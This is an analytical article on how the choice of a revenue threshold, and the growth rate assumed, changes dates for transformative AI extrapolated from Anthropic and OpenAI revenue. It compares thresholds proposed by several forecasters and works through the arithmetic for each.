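# How the choice of revenue threshold shifts extrapolated dates of transformative AI

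## How does revenue growth yield a date for transformative AI?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some forecasters date its arrival by extending the growth of AI companies' revenue until it reaches a chosen level, and they disagree about the level. Suppose that Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of the Claude and ChatGPT models, together take in $130 billion a year and that this sum triples every year. If it keeps tripling, raising the chosen level from $10 trillion a year to $100 trillion postpones the date by about 2 years. If the growth rate instead falls by 30% each time revenue doubles, which is one published form of slowing growth, the same change postpones it by about 37 years. (Both figures are this reference's own calculations, as are the other dates and gaps worked out from that starting point.)

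Every revenue-based forecast of transformative AI has three inputs. The starting revenue is what AI companies take in now, and the growth path is an assumption about how fast that revenue will rise. The threshold is the annual revenue that the forecaster takes as the sign that transformative AI has arrived. Proposed thresholds range from $100 billion to the size of the world economy. Only the starting revenue can be looked up, and even that takes some accounting to determine.

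Revenue is an attractive measure of a technology because it records what people pay for. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, shows what a model can do under test conditions, but a developer can raise the score by training on material close to the test without making the model more useful. It is harder to get businesses to keep paying for something that doesn't help them. By the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). In *An update on AI's most important number*, written for the research group Epoch AI, You and Bye (2026) treat revenue as a "real-world handle" on how useful the models are. They also describe a causal link in which revenue, and the investment it attracts, pays for computing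 power, which makes better models, which bring in more revenue.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of ability, though. It rises when models improve, but also when more people adopt existing models. You and Bye think it would almost certainly keep growing for a while if progress stopped tomorrow. Revenue could therefore approach a threshold without any improvement in the models, or lag behind a jump in ability that few customers had yet put to use. It can also be manipulated. The choice between two lawful accounting rules changes OpenAI's figure by $20 billion, as discussed below.

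### From growth to a date

The growth multiple is the factor by which revenue rises in a year, so a multiple of 3× means that revenue triples. Forecasters usually plot this growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal vertical distances represent equal multiples, so $10 billion is as far from $100 billion as $1 trillion is from $10 trillion. Revenue that triples every year forms a straight line on this scale, rather than the steepening curve it forms on an ordinary one. You and Bye plot the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI this way. To get a date, a forecaster extends the line until it reaches the threshold and reads off the year.

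The same thing can be done without a chart. The growth rate, written g, is the natural logarithm of the growth multiple: 1.10 for tripling, 0.69 for doubling, 0.41 for a 50% rise. (A g of 1.10 does not mean 110% growth. Tripling is a rise of 200%.) The logarithm earns its place because multiples compound while logarithms add. Two years of tripling make a ninefold rise, and they make a total of 1.10 + 1.10 on the logarithmic scale. With the same growth multiple every year, then:

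years to threshold = ln(threshold ÷ starting revenue) ÷ g

A threshold of $10 trillion is about 77 times $130 billion. The natural logarithm of 77 is 4.34, and dividing that by 1.10 gives a little under four years. Counting from the end of October 2026, the date is October 2030. Raising the threshold to $100 trillion makes the ratio ten times larger, which adds the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.30, to the 4.34. Dividing 2.30 by 1.10 gives the extra 2.1 years.

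When growth slows, each tenfold increase in revenue takes longer than the one before. If the growth rate starts at 1.10 and falls by 30% with each doubling, revenue is growing by only about 12% a year when it reaches $10 trillion and by less than 4% a year as it nears $100 trillion. The increase from $10 trillion to $100 trillion therefore takes 37 years.

Assuming constant growth of 3× a year, You and Bye find that the revenue of the leading AI companies would match today's world economy in about six years. They call this extrapolation very naive and do not offer it as a reasonable forecast. They use it to argue that either growth will slow within six years or AI will by then have dramatically reshaped the economy. That seems the right way to read the extrapolation. It also means that agreeing on a revenue threshold is not enough to settle on a date, because the date also depends on whether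 growth stays constant until revenue reaches that threshold.

### The starting revenue

The revenue figures that AI companies give investors are mostly run rates. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. For example, a company that takes in $5 billion in one month has a run rate of $60 billion. A fast-growing company's run rate is well above what it has earned in any year so far. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported $33.2 billion of revenue for the first nine months of 2026 and a run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October.

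The $81 billion is the better documented of the two companies' figures. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) takes it from an amendment to Anthropic's S-1, the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 (thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days), then adds one month's subscription fees multiplied by 12. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026), had already described the same formula in May.

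Multiplying by 13 makes the run rate volatile, since an extra $1 billion of usage fees in a single four-week window adds $13 billion to it. Ehsan calculates that the run rate rose about 14% in October alone, from roughly $71 billion. Anthropic cautions in the filing that the number is neither official revenue nor a forecast, that nobody outside the company has verified it, that holidays can make it swing, and that it can include money from customers later found to have broken the usage policies. The company also warns that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

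Anthropic's third-quarter revenue provides a rough test of whether $81 billion is inflated. Under GAAP, the standard US accounting rules, that revenue was $16.956 billion, or about $68 billion annualized. The middle of the quarter falls in mid-August, two months before the middle of the 28-day window in mid-October, and revenue that triples in a year rises by about a fifth in two months. Adding a fifth to $68 billion gives a little over $81 billion, so ordinary growth is enough to explain the gap. The test is limited because it assumes the same growth multiple as the base case.

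OpenAI is still a private company, and its revenue figures come from people who have seen them. On 29 September Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion. Nine days later, a Reuters story published by KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, gave a figure of almost $50 billion. The gap comes from how sales through cloud providers are counted, not from lost business. These providers rent out computing power and also resell AI models. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives an example. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales like this. Both methods comply with GAAP. OpenAI had produced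 the $70 billion figure using Anthropic's method for investors who wanted to compare the two companies.

OpenAI's method for calculating its run rate is less clear. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes it as subscription income plus recent usage projected over a year, which sounds close to Anthropic's method. OpenAI declined to explain its calculation to Forlini (2026) for the article *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports actual revenue of $10 billion for that quarter, which is $40 billion at a yearly rate.

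Adding $81 billion to almost $50 billion gives the base case: a combined run rate of $130 billion at the end of October 2026, growing 3× a year. The sum joins two different dates, since OpenAI's figure is for September. That matters little here, because Forlini has OpenAI's run rate still at roughly $50 billion at the end of November. (Two flat months at OpenAI do sit awkwardly beside an assumption of tripling, and the revenue record since 2023 has to decide how much weight they deserve.)

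The sum also combines revenue counted under two different accounting rules, and this matters more. The total would be about $150 billion if both companies counted cloud sales as Anthropic does, and nearer $125 billion if both counted them as OpenAI does. The lower figure relies on the Reuters analysis in the KSL story, which found that sales through cloud partners made up half of Anthropic's revenue last year and that the partners keep about 16% of those sales. Subtracting the partners' share lowers Anthropic's run rate by about 8%, if those proportions still hold. The base case falls between the two totals, closer to the lower one.

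A forecaster could also start from the revenue of a wider market. You and Bye cite an estimate by Exponential View, a technology research newsletter, that the generative AI industry had a run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026. The estimate excludes double counting, which occurs when one company sells a product built on another's model and both book the sale. It is four months older than the base case and still a third higher. The argument for the narrower base is that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to make up most of the frontier market and are reported on often enough to track the growth monthly.

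| Starting revenue | Annual rate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue of both companies, times four | about $108 billion | July to September 2026 |
| Both run rates, cloud sales counted OpenAI's way | about $125 billion | September and October 2026 |
| **Base case: each company's own method** | **about $130 billion** | **September and October 2026** |
| Both run rates, cloud sales counted Anthropic's way | about $150 billion | September and October 2026 |
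| Whole generative AI market (Exponential View) | about $175 billion | June 2026 |

Under constant growth, replacing $130 billion with any of these figures moves a date by little more than three months. The wide spread therefore has little effect on the dates, even though everything else builds on this number.

### The size of the world economy

The highest thresholds are about as large as the world's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything that all countries produce in a year. The base case sets world GDP at $120 trillion, which is slightly out of date. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published its latest projections in October in its *World Economic Outlook* (2026). Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart based on those projections, puts world GDP at just over $128 trillion for 2026, and the base case is about 6% lower. The base case is much closer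 to the 2025 figure, which was $118.2 trillion in the April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) and $118.35 trillion in the World Bank data in *Gross Domestic Product for World*, published by FRED, the US central bank's statistics service.

These totals convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. The IMF also publishes totals at purchasing power parity, which account for a dollar buying more in poorer countries and put world output in 2026 at $222.8 trillion. Market rates are the better match here because AI companies convert their foreign earnings at those rates. However, GDP leaves out what firms buy from one another to make their products, while a company's revenue includes the cost of those purchases. An AI industry with revenue of $120 trillion would therefore not be equivalent to one that produced all of today's world output, so the comparison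 gives only a sense of scale.

An estimate of $120 trillion for world GDP is precise enough to give a sense of scale, because using $128 trillion would delay the date at which revenue matches world GDP by only about three weeks if revenue triples each year. The combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI is now roughly a thousandth of world GDP, so it would have to double just under ten times to match it.

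## Which revenue thresholds have been proposed?

Few of the forecasters who have proposed a revenue threshold were trying to predict when transformative AI itself would arrive. Some were predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can do almost everything people can do. Others were predicting when AI would automate all remote work or make a given contribution to GDP. The forecasters also count different revenue, from one company's sales to those of a whole industry.

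### $100 billion

The best-known $100 billion figure is a contractual threshold for profit rather than revenue. Under early agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a test for AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which would be hard to apply in a dispute. The companies agreed on a more concrete test in 2023, according to a report by The Information quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. When the report appeared, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The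 Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

The yearly revenue implied by a total profit depends on the profit margin and on how many years the profit is earned over. To make $100 billion in profit, a company needs $400 billion of total sales at a 25% margin and more than $3 trillion at a 3% margin.

The test no longer matters. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later, Microsoft (2026) announced an amendment that uses calendar dates instead of a definition of AGI. OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models through 2032. Willison takes this to be the end of the AGI clause.

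In 2026 Thomas Larsen, an AI forecaster, argued that the leading AI company will have annual revenue of between $100 billion and $10 trillion when AGI arrives. AGI here means that losing the AIs would slow AI research more than losing the humans would.

Larsen chose the lower end mainly by converting a judgment about AGI dates into dollars. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years and stood at $10 billion at the end of 2025, so the same trend would take it to $100 billion at the end of 2026. Larsen thought AGI within that year was possible but unlikely. A forecaster who uses the lower end to work out the earliest date for AGI will therefore get Larsen's judgment back.

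Whether revenue has passed $100 billion depends on which companies the forecaster counts. Larsen counts only the leading company, Anthropic, whose revenue is still below that level, but the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is above it.

### The Walmart objection

A critic of Larsen's argument considered $100 billion far too low, because Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year and Toyota about $330 billion, and neither company is close to AGI. The critic wanted a minimum of $1 trillion and leaned toward $10 trillion. Estrada (2026) reported in Fortune that Walmart's revenue in its last fiscal year was $713.2 billion, slightly less than Amazon's $716.9 billion.

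Another participant replied that Walmart has captured a large share of existing spending rather than creating new consumption. If its revenue doubled next year, it would probably have taken customers from other shops, since people would hardly start buying twice as much. Walmart's accounts fit this description. Inside Retail's *What's driving Walmart's narrow race with Amazon* (2026) gives a gross margin of 24% for the latest quarter, so about 76 cents of every dollar of revenue went on the goods themselves. Net profit for the year was $22.3 billion, or 3% of revenue.

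The reply only partly answers the objection. At that margin Walmart keeps about $170 billion a year after paying for its goods, still well above $100 billion. AI companies also pass on a good part of their revenue, mostly to suppliers of computing power, and some of what customers pay them used to go to other software or outside contractors. So a forecaster can't rely on large revenue alone, and also needs a reason to think that AI revenue of that size would come with much larger effects on the economy.

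### $600 billion

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, offered such a reason in 2025. Greenblatt's milestone is AI that accounts for 20% of US GDP, about $6 trillion a year. Customers usually pay less for a product than it is worth to them, so AI companies collect only part of the value they create. Greenblatt supposes that the gain to GDP is ten times the revenue, so the milestone corresponds to $600 billion in annual revenue. (Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* puts US GDP at $31.8 trillion, which would raise the result to about $640 billion.) If revenue triples every year, most of the gain arrives in the last year before the threshold, and Greenblatt expects GDP to grow by roughly 10% in that year.

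Greenblatt makes clear that the multiplier of ten is a guess. It would be smaller if AI mostly displaced other products without adding much output, or if AI companies kept more of the value. For the same milestone, a multiplier of 5 gives a threshold of $1.2 trillion, and a multiplier of 3 gives $2 trillion.

These figures are for US sales. Greenblatt assumes that AI companies make half their revenue in the United States, so $600 billion there corresponds to about $1.2 trillion worldwide, and the two higher figures correspond to $2.4 trillion and $4 trillion. A forecaster who compares $600 billion with the worldwide revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is using a threshold half as high as Greenblatt's.

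### 3% and 5% of world GDP

The midpoint between $100 billion and $100 trillion on a logarithmic scale is about $3.2 trillion. To represent the middle of the range, this report adds two round levels of its own near that midpoint, 3% and 5% of world GDP. Neither is tied to a milestone. With world GDP at $120 trillion, they equal $3.6 trillion and $6 trillion.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has sketched how a single company could earn nearly that much. He values all the world's labor at $60 trillion a year. A company that supplied a quarter of it, at a fifth of what human workers cost, would take in $3 trillion. The same arithmetic is relevant to the higher thresholds. If AI companies did all the world's paid work at that price, they would take in $12 trillion a year, a tenth of world GDP. Amodei expects demand for labor to grow at such a low price, however, which would raise the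 total.

Publicly traded technology companies already take in about $7 trillion a year combined, so $6 trillion of AI revenue would not look revolutionary on its own. The case for a threshold of a few percent of world GDP therefore depends on Greenblatt's multiplier, the number of dollars AI adds to GDP for each dollar of revenue. With a multiplier of ten, $6 trillion of revenue would come with a gain equal to 50% of today's world GDP, compared with 5% for a multiplier of one.

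### $10 trillion

Larsen bases the upper end of the range, $10 trillion in revenue for one company, on the size of the whole AI industry. A company with that revenue would take in about 8% of today's world GDP of $120 trillion. Larsen thinks the whole industry would then take in 50% to 100% of today's world GDP, and that AGI would probably exist by then.

Larsen's estimate of industry revenue from company revenue looks too high, because it gives the leading company only a tenth to a fifth of all AI revenue. Anthropic's run rate at the end of July was $65 billion, about a third of a generative AI market that You and Bye describe as approaching $200 billion. At that share, $10 trillion for the leading company would mean about $30 trillion for the industry, or a quarter of world GDP. Larsen's conclusion may still hold, since a quarter of world GDP is enormous, and You and Bye think that even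 a new industry of more than $10 trillion a year would affect the world dramatically.

People disagree about whether a company would need AGI to earn $10 trillion. One defender of the argument reasoned that a company with that much revenue must be selling its AI to almost every industry, and that it could not sell to enough of them if the AI lacked some major human skill. A skeptic answered that an AI only slightly better than today's might earn that much after another decade of adoption, even if it were poor at comedy, physical work or designing better AI. The skeptic's reason was that the world probably already spends about $10 trillion on engineering, medical, legal and similar expertise.

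The defender largely conceded and made a narrower claim. If a company reached $10 trillion by 2029, slightly improved models could not explain it, because businesses would not have had time to build products on them and reorganize whole industries around them. On this view, revenue of $10 trillion is strong evidence of AGI if it comes within three years, and much weaker evidence if it comes in the 2040s. Slower growth therefore delays the date at which revenue reaches the threshold and also weakens the reason for treating that date as the arrival of AGI.

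### $20 trillion

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, starts from wages. The milestone is the full automation of remote work, meaning all the jobs that people can do from home, and the threshold is roughly what those jobs pay:

1. Labor receives about 60% of US GDP.
2. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, an estimate that Erdil takes from the economists Dingel and Neiman. Together the two shares give about $7.4 trillion a year.
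3. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion.
4. Most other countries have a smaller share of jobs that can be done remotely, so Erdil lowers the figure to $20 trillion.

The size of the cut in the last step was chosen by judgment, without a calculation. The US figure is also slightly out of date. Applying the same shares to a $31.8 trillion economy gives $8.8 trillion, and repeating the remaining steps with the same proportional cut gives about $23 trillion.

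Erdil's threshold depends more on the unstated assumption that AI suppliers will collect as much as the workers used to earn. In a reply, Greenblatt accepted Erdil's milestone and the $20 trillion value of automating remote work, but assumed that AI companies would keep a tenth of that value, which lowers the threshold tenfold to $2 trillion. At Amodei's price of a fifth of human cost, the threshold would be $4 trillion.

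Competition between AI developers is a reason to side with Greenblatt, since it should push prices well below wages. But in the same essay, Erdil argues that AI systems able to do all remote work will initially need at least as much computing as the brains of the people they replace, and won't be much faster at most tasks. If that is right, AI labor may not be much cheaper than human labor at first. Neither forecaster offers data on the share that AI companies will keep.

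The threshold also doesn't suit the revenue that Erdil extrapolates, which is the chip designer Nvidia's. Nvidia publishes quarterly accounts, and its customers include large technology companies as well as AI developers, so its sales cover more of the industry. But Nvidia's revenue is a cost to the companies that sell AI work, so if Nvidia alone had revenue of $20 trillion, those companies would need even more to make a profit. Elsewhere in the essay, Erdil treats annual spending of $10 trillion on data-center computing as enormous, and as a sensible point at which to expect AI work to overtake human work in economic importance. By that reasoning, the $20 trillion threshold is at least twice as high as it should be for Nvidia.

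### $100 trillion

The highest proposed threshold is $100 trillion, from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an update from the group that published the *AI 2027* scenario. As a simple alternative to its own model, the group extrapolates the revenue of frontier AI companies until it reaches this level, which is most of world GDP. It concedes that this is somewhat silly, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector leveled off, but thinks AI could be an exception because it can in principle do everything.

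The group gives the method some weight but prefers to extrapolate what AI systems can do, partly because it is unsure what level of revenue would count as AGI. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began using the leading developer's revenue to help date a narrower milestone, automated coding, but it still considered the right level uncertain. Any revenue above $60 trillion would be "most of world GDP", so the phrase does not require $100 trillion, which is 83% of world GDP.

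If AI revenue reached a very high threshold, close to today's entire world output, hardly anyone could dispute that AI was transformative, because slightly better chatbots could not earn that much. But the economy might be transformed long before revenue got that high. On Amodei's figures, AI could do all of today's paid work for $12 trillion a year, and revenue would approach $100 trillion only after the economy had grown a great deal.

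High thresholds are also more vulnerable to the objection, raised by another critic of Larsen, that the extrapolation is circular. If AI revenue can reach $10 trillion only once AGI exists, then any reason to expect that revenue must already be a reason to expect AGI, and the extrapolation adds no separate evidence. The critic compared this to concluding that a puppy is a mutant because it has doubled in size in a few weeks and, on that trend, will outgrow every dog that ever lived, which only a mutant could do. One reply is that puppies are known to stop growing, whereas nothing in principle stops AI from doing every job in the economy. Another is that the revenue trend is evidence of how quickly AI is becoming more useful.

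Both answers seem fair, but any choice of threshold still involves a trade-off. A low threshold such as $100 billion may give a false alarm, because AI companies could reach it without AGI. A forecaster who extends the trend to $100 trillion has already assumed that AGI is coming, because companies could hardly reach that much revenue without it.

### The range as a whole

The proposed thresholds range from $100 billion to $100 trillion, a factor of 1,000. A modest part of that gap arises because the thresholds count different sets of revenue. Larsen's $100 billion is for the leading company alone. Anthropic has 62% of the two companies' combined revenue in the base case, so his threshold corresponds to about $160 billion for both. Greenblatt's $600 billion covers only US sales, and it doubles when the rest of the world is included. Most of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about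 the milestone and about how much of AI's value its sellers will keep.

The table gives each threshold as its author stated it, without these corrections. It leaves out the $100 billion in the Microsoft contract because that figure was for total profit.

| Threshold (annual revenue) | Author and milestone | Revenue counted | Share of world GDP | Multiple of base case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Larsen: AGI, lower end | Leading AI company | 0.08% | 0.8× |
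| $600 billion | Greenblatt: AI accounts for 20% of US GDP | AI companies' US sales | 0.5% | 4.6× |
| $2 trillion | Greenblatt: full automation of remote work | All AI companies | 1.7% | 15× |
| $3.6 trillion | Middle of the range, no milestone | All AI companies | 3% | 28× |
| $6 trillion | Middle of the range, no milestone | All AI companies | 5% | 46× |
| $10 trillion | Larsen: AGI, upper end | Leading AI company | 8.3% | 77× |
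| $20 trillion | Erdil: full automation of remote work | Nvidia | 17% | 154× |
| $100 trillion | AI Futures Project: AGI, with AI revenue at most of world GDP | Frontier AI companies | 83% | 769× |

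## How far apart are the dates if growth stays constant?

If revenue triples every year from the base case, it reaches $1 trillion in September 2028 and $100 trillion in November 2032. The higher threshold is a hundred times as large, yet its date is only about four years later. (These dates, and the recalculations of other forecasters' dates below, are this reference's own.)

### The waiting time

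With constant growth, revenue after t years is R0 × e^(gt), where R0 is the starting revenue and g the growth rate. Setting this equal to the threshold T and solving for t gives the earlier formula for the waiting time:

t = ln(T ÷ R0) ÷ g

Raising the threshold tenfold lengthens the waiting time by exactly ln(10) ÷ g, because ln(10T ÷ R0) equals ln(10) + ln(T ÷ R0). The extra time doesn't depend on T or R0. Revenue therefore takes as long to grow from $1 trillion to $10 trillion as from $10 trillion to $100 trillion, and the accounting dispute over OpenAI's revenue doesn't affect the length of either step.

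At a constant growth rate, revenue takes as long to grow from $10 trillion to $100 trillion as from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, because the yearly gains grow along with revenue. If revenue triples every year, it is at about $33 trillion a year before it reaches $100 trillion. The gain in that last year is about $67 trillion, more than half of today's world GDP.

The next table shows how much a higher threshold delays the extrapolated date at five growth multiples. A thousandfold increase covers the whole range of proposed thresholds, from $100 billion to $100 trillion.

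| Growth multiple | Growth rate g | Delay from doubling the threshold | Delay from a tenfold step | Delay from a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.69 | 12 months | 3.3 years | 10.0 years |
| 3× | 1.10 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 4.1× | 1.41 | 5.9 months | 1.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 7.5× | 2.01 | 4.1 months | 1.1 years | 3.4 years |
| 10× | 2.30 | 3.6 months | 1.0 years | 3.0 years |

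Some disputes over thresholds look minor when converted into time. Greenblatt's $600 billion figure doubles if it has to cover worldwide revenue instead of US revenue, which delays the date by less than eight months if revenue grows 3× a year. Greenblatt and Erdil differ by a factor of ten on how much of the value of remote work AI companies will collect, which shifts the date by 2.1 years at the same growth rate.

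### Dates from the base case

The table below starts from $130 billion at the end of October 2026 and adds a slower and a faster annual growth multiple to the base case. The faster one, 7.5×, is You and Bye's estimate of the annual pace at which Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue grew between the start of 2026 and August. The slower one, 2×, is below the multiples they give for 2024 (3.1×) and 2025 (4.7×).

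| Threshold | At 2× a year | At 3× a year (base case) | At 7.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | passed by August 2026 | passed by August 2026 | passed by August 2026 |
| $1 trillion | 2.9 years, October 2029 | 1.9 years, September 2028 | 1.0 years, November 2027 |
| $3.6 trillion | 4.8 years, August 2031 | 3.0 years, November 2029 | 1.6 years, June 2028 |
| $6 trillion | 5.5 years, May 2032 | 3.5 years, April 2030 | 1.9 years, September 2028 |
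| $10 trillion | 6.3 years, February 2033 | 4.0 years, October 2030 | 2.2 years, December 2028 |
| $20 trillion | 7.3 years, February 2034 | 4.6 years, June 2031 | 2.5 years, April 2029 |
| $100 trillion | 9.6 years, June 2036 | 6.0 years, November 2032 | 3.3 years, February 2030 |

The annual growth multiple matters at least as much as the threshold. For $10 trillion, the date is December 2028 with a multiple of 7.5× and February 2033 with a multiple of 2×. That 4.1-year difference is about as large as the effect of a hundredfold change in the threshold at 3×. The multiple matters more for higher thresholds because revenue has to grow for longer to reach them. Using 2× instead of 7.5× delays the date by 1.9 years at $1 trillion and 6.3 years at $100 trillion. So even if growth stays constant, it is more useful to argue about whether revenue will double or triple each year than about whether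 the threshold should be $10 trillion or $20 trillion.

All of these dates are for when the annualized run rate reaches the threshold. When revenue triples every year, the revenue a company has earned over the past twelve months is about 61% of its current run rate. Dates based on a full year of earned revenue would therefore be about five and a half months later for every threshold, and the gaps between them would stay the same.

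The base case also treats two very different companies as one. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate has been flat since September, and according to Forlini, it was about 20% below the company's expectations at the end of November. Suppose OpenAI stays at $50 billion while Anthropic triples every year from $81 billion. Combined revenue then grows by a factor of only 2.2 in the first year, but the factor rises back toward 3 as Anthropic's share of the total grows. Combined revenue reaches $10 trillion in March 2031 instead of October 2030. The delay is only five months, even though OpenAI now brings in almost two fifths of the revenue, but it stays that short only if Anthropic keeps tripling.

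### Checking the published dates

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1× a year, and calculated that it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The formula gives the same date. The threshold is 5,000 times the starting revenue, and dividing the natural logarithm of 5,000 (8.52) by that of 4.1 (1.41) gives 6.0 years.

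The group was unsure what level of revenue would count as AGI, but with growth this fast the answer makes little difference. Its own starting revenue and growth multiple give these dates:

- $1 trillion in October 2028
- $10 trillion in May 2030
- $100 trillion in January 2032

A threshold that is too high by a factor of 100 makes the forecast a little over three years too late. (It can still change how the forecast sounds. One member of the group summed up the result as "Early 2030s", which would be wrong for a threshold of $1 trillion.)

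Revenue has since risen above that path, which reaches only about $65 billion at the end of October 2026, half the base case of $130 billion. Restarting from $130 billion with the same 4.1× multiple moves the $100 trillion date six months earlier, to July 2031. Lowering the multiple to 3× then delays it by sixteen months, to November 2032, so a modest change in assumed growth shifts the date more than ten months of unexpectedly high revenue.

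You and Bye's figure of about six years, counted from August 2026, is rounded. They treat tripling every year as roughly tenfold growth every two years, which would multiply revenue by 1,000 in six years. Exact tripling would multiply it by 729, taking their starting figure of $105 billion to $77 trillion. Revenue would need another five months, until January 2033, to reach a world GDP of $120 trillion. The base case gives the same month because combined revenue grew at an annual pace close to 3× between August and October.

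They also estimate that, on this trend, the leading AI companies are one to two years from matching the largest technology companies. In the base case, the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI passes Amazon's latest annual revenue, $717 billion, in May 2028, which is within that range.

Greenblatt's 2025 estimate started from about $20 billion of AI revenue that year, half of it in the United States, and assumed revenue would triple each year. At that rate, US revenue takes 3.7 years to rise sixtyfold to $600 billion. Counting from mid-2025 gives March 2029, within his range of early to mid-2029. He allowed about another year in case each dollar of AI revenue adds only three to five dollars to GDP, not ten. By the formula, a multiplier of five adds 7.6 months and a multiplier of three adds 13. From the base case, AI revenue reaches the equivalent worldwide threshold of $1.2 trillion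 in November 2028, four or five months earlier than in the original estimate.

### Larsen's two-year window

Larsen extrapolates one company's revenue, using a much faster growth rate. If Anthropic keeps growing tenfold a year from the $10 billion it had at the end of 2025, its revenue reaches $100 billion at the end of 2026, $1 trillion a year later and $10 trillion at the end of 2028. Larsen's revenue range for AGI is $100 billion to $10 trillion, so on this trend AGI arrives between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

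The threshold is uncertain by a factor of 100, but the window is only two years wide because revenue growing 10× a year increases 100-fold in two years. If Anthropic's revenue instead triples every year from $81 billion, the same two thresholds give a window from January 2027 to March 2031. If it doubles every year, the window runs from February 2027 to October 2033. The early end hardly moves because Anthropic's revenue is already close to the lower threshold of $100 billion.

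Larsen thought that growth would probably slow, but could imagine it continuing until AGI. One commenter doubted that it would continue, because Anthropic had grown partly by giving customers a larger share of its computing power, and its total computing power would only about triple in 2027. For revenue to rise tenfold that year, Anthropic would also have to earn about three times as much from each unit of computing, and then do the same again in 2028. Another commenter noted that if the trend held, Anthropic's annual revenue would be $10 trillion at the end of 2028, compared with a projected $800 billion for OpenAI.

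Anthropic has so far stayed ahead of Larsen's path, but by less and less:

| End of month, 2026 | Larsen's path (10× a year from $10 billion) | Anthropic's run rate | Lead over the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | $38 billion | $65 billion | 70% |
| September | $56 billion | about $71 billion | 26% |
| October | $68 billion | about $81 billion | 19% |
| December | $100 billion | | |

To reach $100 billion by the end of the year, Anthropic would have to grow by about 11% a month in November and December. It grew by 14% in October, by Ehsan's calculation, but by only about 9% over August and September combined. Larsen's date for $100 billion is probably right to within a month or two.

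The date for $10 trillion looks much less secure. Tenfold yearly growth requires 78% growth every quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and about 47% in the third. Third-quarter revenue was still twelve times that of a year earlier, so a yearly comparison does not yet show the slowdown. Four quarters of 47% growth would multiply revenue by about 4.7, and at that pace Anthropic would reach $10 trillion in December 2029, a year later than on Larsen's path. If revenue only tripled each year, it would get there more than two years later than on that path. The 19% lead brings the date forward by only about four weeks.

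### Is the argument circular?

The critic who made the puppy comparison accepted that AI differs from puppies but still thought the argument was circular. Someone who thinks that only AGI could bring in $10 trillion, and that AGI is 20 years away, will also expect that revenue in about 20 years. An extrapolation that reaches it in three years gives them no reason to change their mind. The critic made the same point about Uber, saying that if its revenue grows for long enough, half the world's population will have to drive for it.

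Another participant reached the same conclusion with a shorter argument. "Without AGI, the trend will break" is logically equivalent to "if the trend doesn't break, there will be AGI", so anyone who already believes the first claim learns nothing new from the second.

A defender of Larsen replied that the problem lay in the term AGI and suggested dropping it. The claim would then be that, at its current rate of revenue growth, Claude will take over large parts of the economy within a couple of years. The critic agreed that this was the change they wanted. The revised claim is better because a reader can dispute the growth without first settling what AGI is, but it still includes no reason to expect the growth to continue.

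The objection seems to hold for future revenue but not for past revenue. Suppose, as a toy example, that in 2023, when AI revenue was about $1 billion a year, a forecaster thought the growth trend was equally likely to break at any point on a logarithmic scale of revenue between $1 billion and $100 trillion. That range contains five tenfold steps. Revenue reaches $10 trillion on trend only if the break comes in the last step, so the forecaster gave that outcome a 20% chance. Revenue has since grown to $130 billion without a break, which leaves 2.9 steps and raises the chance to 35%. This update relies on the revenue record and doesn't assume anything about AGI.

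But the example leaves a 65% chance that growth breaks before $10 trillion, and no past revenue figure can rule that out. The 35% also depends heavily on the starting assumption. A forecaster who expected AI to level off where earlier technologies did would have started far below 20% and would still be well below 35% now.

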